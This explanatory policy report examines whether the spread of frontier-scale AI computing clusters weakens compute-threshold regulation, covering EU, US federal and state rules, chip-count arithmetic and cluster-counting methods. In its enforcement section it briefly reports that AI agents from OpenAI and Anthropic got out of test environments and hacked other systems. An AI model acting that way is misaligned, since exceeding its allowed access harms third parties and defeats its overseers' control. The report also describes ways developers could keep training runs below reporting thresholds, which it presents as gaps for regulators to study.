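# Whether a growing number of frontier-scale computing clusters weakens compute-based oversight of AI

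## What compute-based oversight is and why it assumes few developers

Compute-based oversight is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, used to build models. Governments may place duties on anyone who trains a model above a set amount of computation, require operators to report their large computing facilities, or control who can buy the chips. The European Union and the United States adopted versions of this approach from 2023 onwards, when very few organisations could pay for the largest models. Facilities big enough to train such models have multiplied since. Whether this weakens oversight depends on how far the numbers of owners and developers have also grown, because a new facility may belong to an existing owner or be used by an existing developer.

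### How training uses compute

A large AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pre-training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then refine in post-training by training it further on selected examples or rewarding good answers. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

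Engineers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition, and a model's training compute is the total used to train it. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses a theoretical speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second for the Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. Real runs are slower because chips wait for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical speed that a run achieves, and 40% is a reasonable working assumption. At that rate, one H100 performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time takes a little over 32,000 H100s.

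A cluster is a group of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one training run. Since clusters contain different chips, analysts state their capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts between chips by their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. This is convenient but does not capture how well a chip performs on a particular job. In this report, a "frontier-scale cluster" is one that can complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days, which takes about 30,000 H100e after rounding. The report also uses three higher thresholds, 100,000, 300,000 and 1 million H100e, at which a cluster could do roughly 3, 9 and 31 times 10^26 FLOP in the same period.

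US export rules rate individual chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100, that is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. Halving the bit length roughly doubles a chip's speed, so TPP stays about the same whichever number format the seller quotes.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies; the EU's AI Act has one at 10^25 FLOP. Developers know how much compute they plan to use before a training run starts. Regulating dangerous capabilities themselves would be more direct, but Belfield explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release, by which time someone may have stolen or misused it. Compute also tracks capability reasonably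 well, since a model's performance on its training objective improves smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together. It is still a rough proxy. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, reached superhuman performance with less than 10^23 FLOP, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use.

### Four properties of compute

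Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a concentrated industry supplies it. Anyone with a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can easily share it, and nobody has a good way to measure talent. Each of compute's four properties depends on something different being scarce.

Large AI data centers are detectable because of their size. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* shows for a site in Texas. Detection does not require clusters to be few, because a gigawatt site is just as conspicuous when there are fifty of them. It does require a training run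 to stay inside one large site or a handful of them, and each additional site adds to the work of looking. Epoch AI estimated that its public database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A photograph also cannot show whose model is running inside a building, so a regulator has to ask the owner. Detecting a training run, as opposed to a data center, therefore depends on there being few owners and on their answering.

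Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can refuse it to others, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Most AI developers rent chips from a compute provider, an organisation that operates AI chips and lets others use them. A customer who uses part of a provider's facility is a tenant, and a facility with several tenants is multi-tenant. Whoever holds a chip can exclude others from it however many clusters exist, but a government can do so only through the owner or operator. A government's ability to exclude users therefore depends on there being few owners, all within reach of the law. Having few users also helps, since a provider must know which tenant to cut off.

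Compute is quantifiable because anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed, the hours of use and the utilisation can calculate how much a run used. This calculation does not depend on anything being scarce. But a threshold applies to a model's total compute, so if a developer splits one run evenly across three providers, each provider's records show only a third of it, and someone has to see all three sets of records to know the total. That information can come from monitoring, which is continuing observation of how chips are used, or from verification, which means checking a developer's or provider's declaration against independent evidence. Both get harder as more owners are involved in a single run, but not much harder when one owner opens another building.

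New clusters don't make chip production less concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC needs. Three firms produce most of the high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts Nvidia's share of the AI computing capacity in use at over 66% in late 2025. Huawei, which export controls cut off from TSMC, already has a second, smaller supply chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. But controlling production doesn't determine where the chips end up. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would fill about 22 frontier-scale clusters if someone gathered the chips together.

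### Four counts that people confuse

"The number of clusters is growing" can refer to any of four quantities.

The first is sites. Epoch AI treats an AI data center as one or more buildings, usually within 10 kilometres of each other, with a shared hardware owner or facility operator. The buildings need not form one network, so a site can contain several clusters. A training run can also span several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that developers have already trained several frontier models by combining data centers.

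The companies that own AI hardware are not the same set as the companies that develop AI. Oracle owns the site in Texas known as OpenAI Stargate Abilene. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google's chips serve its own AI laboratory, its other products and outside cloud customers.

Most compute-based rules are meant to reach developers, the organisations that train models. Many tenants never train a large model and instead run finished ones or use the chips for something else.

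The number of models above a threshold can rise while the other three stay the same. In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) extrapolates from past spending on compute and forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The paper also tests a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. This threshold captures a median of only 14 to 16 models a year, with little trend. Most of the forecast growth therefore comes from keeping the threshold fixed while developers' training runs get larger.

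An invented case shows how much the numbers of sites, developers and large models can diverge. Two cloud companies, Alder and Birch, own two sites each and rent them to three developers, each of which trains one model a year above the threshold. Five years later, Alder and Birch own twenty sites each. The same three developers rent all of them, use most of the new capacity to run their products and experiments, and train four such models a year each. In a second version, Alder and Birch keep their four original sites, fit them with faster chips and take on twelve new developers, so fifteen developers now train one such model a year each.

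| | At the start | Ten times the sites | Same sites, new tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| Hardware owners | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Organisations that train models | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Models above the threshold, per year | 3 | 12 | 15 |

The middle column would alarm an inspector who had to visit every site. An official who reads the two companies' customer records would see only more computing by familiar developers. In the right-hand column, the same official would find twelve unfamiliar developers, although satellite images show no new sites. OpenAI's growth roughly resembles the middle column. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing capacity rose from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, which is equivalent to more than fifty frontier-scale clusters used by one developer.

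### The case for worry

More clusters mean more sites to monitor, and each site can hold more compute than before. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has 1,475,000 H100e, enough for about 49 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, so regulators with a complete list of sites would still know little about how many large runs were under way. More providers also mean more companies to regulate, some of them new to compliance. A developer who wants to avoid notice can go to the least careful provider, or buy a modest amount of compute from each of several. Splitting a bank deposit to stay under a reporting limit is an offense called structuring, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns of the same practice with compute.

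States are building data centers too. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. A government with its own chips and its own operator can decline to share what it knows. The number of customers is also growing, which adds to the burden of know-your-customer (KYC) rules. These rules require a provider to establish who its customers are, who owns them and, in some schemes, what they use the service for. The best-known laboratories are only some of those customers. Epoch AI pointed out in May 2026 that a lot of the world's AI compute is not used by these laboratories.

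These difficulties compound because a single run may involve a customer in one country, a provider from a second and buildings in a third. If developers learn to train well over ordinary internet connections, they may no longer need large sites. Startups have already pre-trained models across continents, though only with up to 10 billion parameters, far below the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption of centralised, identifiable training "increasingly fragile". It also reports Mueller's view, the bleakest, that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure.

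### The case that few actors remain

But computing at this scale is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene needs $32 billion in construction and equipment, a few thousand workers and about two years. Renting is cheaper. Sastry and colleagues put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at no less than $100 million, but the inputs they list describe a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same prices and utilisation, the larger run would cost roughly $500 million. Chips have become cheaper to use since then, but the leading developers have kept expanding. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

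Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated during the building boom. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In data collected by Richardson and colleagues, US companies operate 18% of the projects outside the United States, but 48% by investment value. Operators from the host country account for a confirmed 11%, though 36% of the value had no identifiable operator. Even so, US regulators may have legal authority over many sites abroad.

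Belfield argues most firmly that frontier regulation can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, each capable of a frontier run only once or twice a year. Sastry and colleagues give a looser figure of "tens of organizations" at the frontier. Kumar and Manning explain why few developers can work at the largest scale. If the year's largest run takes half of all the compute spent on training released models, at most two developers can work at that scale, compared with twenty if it takes 5%. In the past, the largest run's share was mostly between 10% and 50%, which leaves room for two to ten developers. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to join.

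The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. Sastry and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute capability: the compute needed to lead keeps rising, while the compute needed for any fixed level of performance falls every year. If the gravest risks come from the most capable models at any given time, a few very large developers are the right ones to watch for as long as extra compute keeps improving capability. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) disputes that condition, arguing that diminishing returns will let developers with modest budgets come close to the leaders. If instead some fixed level of capability is dangerous in itself, concentration at the top only delays when other developers reach it. That delay is already short for cyber skills. According to Epoch AI, the best model with freely downloadable weights, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as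 well in October 2026 as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

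## What the rules require and how large a cluster each threshold implies

The EU and US rules that use compute thresholds impose duties on whoever develops or sells a large model. None now in force requires a cluster's owner to report the cluster. A new site therefore creates no reporting duty until someone trains a large enough model on it, and regulators then rely on that developer to notify them. The thresholds are also low compared with the sites companies now build. A cluster of 3,250 H100s could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 90 days, and Colossus 2 has roughly 450 times that cluster's capacity.

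### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make exceptions for narrow models, such as one trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They do not have to announce that a training run has passed 10^23 FLOP.

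Heavier duties start at 10^25 FLOP. Above that, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an annotated copy of the legal text. The model's provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider is the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act applies wherever the provider and its chips are located, so a model trained in Texas is covered once its developer offers it in the EU.

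The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers allocate chips well before a run begins, so under the guidelines they are to estimate total compute before the main pre-training run and notify the Commission then if the estimate is above 10^25. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so a provider that honestly estimates 9.5 × 10^24 may end up using 1.2 × 10^25. It must still keep counting during training and notify the Commission if the total passes the threshold.

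The count includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the ten best, the compute for all 100 counts. The count excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the auxiliary models that score answers during training. It also excludes the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Suppose a company trains a parent with 10^26 FLOP, keeps it in-house, and uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate its outputs and train a smaller model on them. The smaller model would stay below the threshold, even though much of its ability came from a training run that used ten times the threshold.

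Providers can contest the presumption by showing that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by arguing that their safeguards make it harmless. The leading models keep improving while the legislated threshold stays at 10^25, so the provider of a model just above it has a better case each year. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, request access to a model, require providers to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.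 Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers as a sequence in which document requests come before evaluations. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation to extend to source code.

The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, prefers to settle matters by talking to providers. It has limited capacity to do anything else. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue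 the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, a developer could run a very large model internally for some time before the Commission had any authority over it.

A provider that fails to notify the Commission of a model faces a fine, and the Commission can itself classify it as having systemic risk once it learns of the model. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. None of these measures helps it discover a training run that nobody has declared.

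The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. It mainly postponed duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and in October 2025 the European Commission (2025) released six outside studies on how to classify models by compute, capability and risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, based on an internal note. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although national governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

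### California, New York and the federal government

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a report when they release such a model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the office summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Unlike the EU, California does not require developers to report that a training run has passed the threshold.

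Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed defined large developers by their spending on training compute. The switch from spending to revenue matters if clusters spread to new owners, because a well-funded newcomer may have 100,000 chips and almost no revenue. Such a company would have met the spending test but escapes the duties that depend on revenue.

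Both laws could still be overturned. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order itself did not pre-empt either law, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. That month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The Information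 reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check how officials choose the models or whether training compute is a factor.

### The cluster reports of Executive Order 14110

The United States once asked for reports on clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first working example of a compute threshold, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Companies had to tell the government about any planned or ongoing training run above 10^26 operations, how they were protecting the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

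A separate duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that this is a different kind of threshold because it applies to owning the machines, whether the owner trains models on them or only runs finished ones. The order set the threshold at a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second, for machines in a single data center joined by connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that is about 101,000 chips. The order did not specify a number format, and counting 8-bit operations would halve the number of chips.

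This threshold was high for its purpose. A cluster of 101,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 run in 29 days at 40% utilisation. A cluster a third of that size could do the same run in 90 days without its owner reporting anything, and so could two medium-sized data centers working together. In those cases the government would have depended on the developer's own report. Where a cluster did meet the threshold, the government could have compared the owner's report with the developer's.

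In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made both kinds of report quarterly. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

No rule in the table below currently requires anyone to register a cluster. The closest EU equivalent is an energy rule that requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their power use and efficiency to a European database. The data centers do not have to report which chips they hold or who uses them.

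| Rule | Compute threshold | Who reports to whom | When | Duty attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Provider to the European Commission | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or expecting to | A model on the EU market |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Developer to the public and the Office of Emergency Services | At release, and within 15 days of an incident | The developer |
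| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations | Large developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours of an incident | The developer |
| US voluntary framework (June 2026) | Not public | Participating developer to the federal government | Up to 30 days before release | A model |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations; 10^20 per second for clusters | Developer or cluster owner to the federal government | On a continuing basis | The developer and, separately, the cluster |

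### From a threshold to a number of chips

The guidelines of the European Commission contain the equation that links a threshold to a cluster:

C = N × L × H × U

The number of chips needed to reach a given threshold is N = C ÷ (L × H × U), where C is the training compute in FLOP, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation.

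At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP in a 90-day run (9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds). Reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold in that time takes roughly 3,250 chips, and each tenfold rise in the threshold requires ten times as many.

| Training compute | 90 days, 40% | 30 days, 40% | 180 days, 40% | 90 days, 30% | 90 days, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
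| 10^23 FLOP | 32 | 97 | 16 | 43 | 26 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 9,740 | 1,620 | 4,330 | 2,600 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 97,400 | 16,200 | 43,300 | 26,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 974,000 | 162,000 | 433,000 | 260,000 |

The 32 chips in the top row would fit in four ordinary eight-chip servers, so a university department could train a model that meets the EU's test for a general-purpose model. Meeting the EU's test for systemic risk requires a cluster that many cloud companies could supply. For comparison, the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in US export rules equals about 760 H100s.

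Training time affects the required cluster size the most. A developer that trained for a year could pass 10^25 FLOP with 800 chips and 10^26 with 8,000. Few would choose to, because the model might be out of date by the time it was finished, but a developer trying to avoid attention might accept that. At a given utilisation, each threshold takes a fixed number of chip-hours, about 7 million for 10^25 and 70 million for 10^26. Providers already record chips and hours for billing, so they can check chip-hours more easily than FLOP.

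Utilisation varies less, and the usual assumptions about it change the number of chips needed to reach the EU's threshold by only a few thousand. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples. One is a language model whose developer reported 370,000 H100 hours, or about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which 171 H100s could do in 90 days.

Number formats have a larger effect than utilisation. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its bit length. A developer who trains entirely in 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the speed and the same utilisation, therefore reaches 10^26 operations with about 16,200 chips over 90 days. Two runs that use the same number of chips for the same time can fall on opposite sides of a threshold because their number formats differ.

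A developer can also estimate training compute from the model's specifications. For many large language models, it is about six times the number of parameters, or weights, multiplied by the number of tokens, the pieces of text the model trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters passes 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The number of parameters alone is a bad guide to training compute, as the Commission's examples show. Training a model with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, whereas training one with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took only 7.5 × 10^22. A regulator who has both the chip records and the model's specifications can compare the two estimates.

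The largest sites could reach these thresholds quickly. By the same equation, the 1,475,000 H100e at Colossus 2 would deliver 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. They would pass 10^25 FLOP in under five hours, 10^26 in about two days and 10^27 in about 20 days. An actual run would probably be slower, because a developer is unlikely to devote the whole site to it and utilisation tends to fall as more chips work together. Even at 20% utilisation, however, the whole site would reach 10^26 in about four days.

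The EU's notification period is two weeks. If a training run is shorter than that, a provider who learned on the first day that it would pass the threshold could finish before the notice was due. The guidelines reduce this problem by asking providers to estimate compute during planning, which for a large run begins long before training. The Commission still relies on the provider to make the estimate on time, because it has no separate record of the cluster that would prompt it to ask.

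The conversion also affects which clusters to count. A count that starts at 30,000 H100e suits the 10^26 threshold in the state laws, but it leaves out clusters of roughly 3,000 to 30,000 H100e, all of which could train a model that the EU presumes to pose systemic risk. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, the minimum cluster size of concern in Europe would rise tenfold.

### How well training compute tracks risk

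These thresholds are useful only if training compute helps predict how dangerous a model is. In her July 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Cohere, 2024), Sara Hooker, head of the research lab at the Canadian AI company Cohere, questioned whether any particular amount of compute marks a change in a model's risk. She found it striking that no model then in use met the criteria in Executive Order 14110.

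A compute threshold assumes that more compute makes a model more capable and that a more capable model is more dangerous. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), written for policymakers, disputes both assumptions. It argues that better data, new designs and improvements after pre-training can raise capability without much extra compute, and that risk also depends on what the training data contained, where people use the model and how much work went into making it safe. Cohere adds that developers may try to stay under a threshold instead of dealing with the risk. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* makes the related point that startups, academics and most Chinese developers are short of chips and already have a strong incentive to use compute more efficiently.

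Cohere notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, a model more than 20 times larger. The gap in training compute is only about fivefold, because Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the Commission's formula, Llama took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24. The comparison still supports Cohere's point that compute alone does not determine how capable a model is, but less strongly than the difference in size suggests. Both models fall below the EU's threshold, so the example does not show that the threshold would miss a dangerous model.

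Two models had passed 10^26 operations by April 2025, so the complaint that no model met the criteria was soon out of date. Critics in Brussels now worry that the EU's threshold covers too many models.

Better algorithms are a more lasting problem. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that they have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If that pace held, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in two and a half years, and the cluster needed to train it in 90 days would shrink from 32,500 H100s to 3,250. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as the ones it was written for, and more of the existing clusters would be able to train them.

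The growing use of compute after pre-training raises a different difficulty. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute (14% in the largest typical case they knew of) and developers repeat it so often that measuring it would be tedious. But they also reported that such improvements could be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, so even then their advice left out a small amount of compute that could greatly improve a model. The advice has become weaker as developers have come to rely more on post-training. The EU and California count post-training by the original developer, which is the better choice.

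Neither counts inference, the compute used to run a finished model. A developer can improve answers by letting a model work longer on each question, so a model below the threshold may perform like one well above it. Over a popular model's lifetime, inference can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Developers can't know before training how much their users will ask for, so inference is a poor basis for an early notice. But many large clusters are used mainly for inference, and a training threshold doesn't bring a cluster that only runs models to a regulator's attention, whereas the cluster reports required by Executive Order 14110 would have covered it.

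Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They argue that a threshold should serve only as an "initial filter". Exceeding it should lead to a notification and closer examination, and test results should then determine which safeguards a developer needs. A filter has to work early and with little effort, which rules out capability tests and the number of users. Training compute is available in advance, and an outside party such as a compute provider can check the figure without learning the model's design. Using less compute to avoid the threshold also makes the model worse if the developer's techniques stay the same.

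This deals well with harmless models above the threshold, whose developers file a notice, undergo some scrutiny and, in the EU, can contest the classification. It does less for dangerous models below the threshold, because it doesn't flag them for scrutiny. The Commission can designate such a model, but has to hear of it first. Heim and Koessler suggest updating thresholds and adding other measures, but concede that it is unclear whether thresholds should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower them, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise them, since more small developers would otherwise come under rules meant for large ones. Evidence that the models already covered are fairly safe is also a reason to raise them.

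Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended the filter in autumn 2024, after California's governor questioned compute thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that used one. The article deals with what it calls anticipated risks, such as help with building a biological weapon, which are likely to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Its best argument is that without a threshold, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt startups most. To keep up with newer methods, the article suggests also counting compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold.

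The article assumes a threshold that rises slowly, so that only a handful of the largest companies have to comply, but the EU's threshold has not risen. The article also dismisses the fear of secret training, because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. That is persuasive for the largest runs, but at the prices Sastry and colleagues used, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $50 million. Far more organisations can afford to risk that much, and their chance of getting caught depends on whether anyone besides the developer can see the run.

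## How to count the clusters that exist and are planned

No rule now in force requires owners to register their clusters, so the best counts come from outside researchers. Epoch AI keeps the most detailed public list. In early December 2026 it covered 99 AI data centers, finished or under construction, with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (power for the computing equipment itself). Its published figures imply that at least 53 sites should hold 30,000 H100e or more by now, including 33 with 100,000 or more, though several of these figures are forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that more than half of the world's AI compute is at sites it does not cover, so the true numbers are higher. How much higher depends on whether those chips are in large or small clusters.

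### Choosing a size line and a unit

Epoch AI's older dataset, GPU Clusters, set its minimum size relative to the world's leading system. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common kind of AI chip.) *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the dataset, included a system if, when it first began operating, it had at least 1% of the leading system's performance. When Colossus 1 took the lead in September 2024 with 100,000 H100e, the minimum was 1,000. Measured against Colossus 2 today, it would be almost 15,000. A moving minimum works well for research on the leading systems, but a regulator needs a fixed one because a legal threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

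To compile the list in *GPU Clusters*, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues ran automated web searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and had a language model pull the names of systems out of the articles. They added entries from public rankings and chip rental marketplaces, then checked each system by hand. The list has over 500 entries, which covered 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. Epoch AI's current database has a fifth as many entries but covers about 46%, so the number of entries is a poor guide to how much compute researchers have found.

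The current database also has a minimum size, which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts at roughly 100 megawatts of IT power once a site is complete, and lower outside the United States. The amount of compute per megawatt varies widely by chip. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data as an interactive chart, lists power and compute for each site. By those figures, 30,000 H100e takes about 26 megawatts with Nvidia's recent B300 chips, 45 with mostly H100s, and 160 with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. With Huawei's chips it takes about 63 megawatts, judging by the site in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

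At the B300's rate, 100 megawatts supports about 115,000 H100e. Epoch AI's coverage of the United States should therefore be fairly good above 100,000 H100e. It should be much patchier at 30,000 H100e, the frontier-scale line, because a cluster of that size may need only a quarter of the power that Epoch AI looks for.

Deciding what counts as one cluster is harder. Epoch AI counts sites, and analysts draw site boundaries differently. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* treats Google's campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, as one group that includes Council Bluffs, across the river in Iowa. Epoch AI has separate entries for Omaha, its suburb Papillion and Council Bluffs (East), which held about 140,000, 80,000 and 160,000 H100e in June. Two of these sites exceed 100,000 H100e and none exceeds 300,000, but merging them gives a single site of 380,000. Merging sites can therefore lower the count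 at smaller size thresholds and raise it at larger ones.

### Finding sites and estimating their chips

Epoch AI starts its search with company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, according to its *Methodology*. Sometimes its researchers begin with only a county. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images, found new buildings on a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched them to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. Large cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

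Permits contain much of the information missing from photographs. Diesel generators pollute, so a US data center usually needs an air quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough generators to power the whole site, so their total capacity is a useful estimate of peak power. The estimate is less reliable for the very largest sites, where backup capacity can be much lower than peak power. Applications for gas turbines may include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Grid operators also announce large new customers.

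To get from a picture to a number of chips, Epoch AI first estimates how much heat the site can shed:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one building in Omaha, the researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts. Few estimates match that closely. Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, and it has made larger errors. Its researchers once mistook condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small for that.

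The next step is to divide the power among chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

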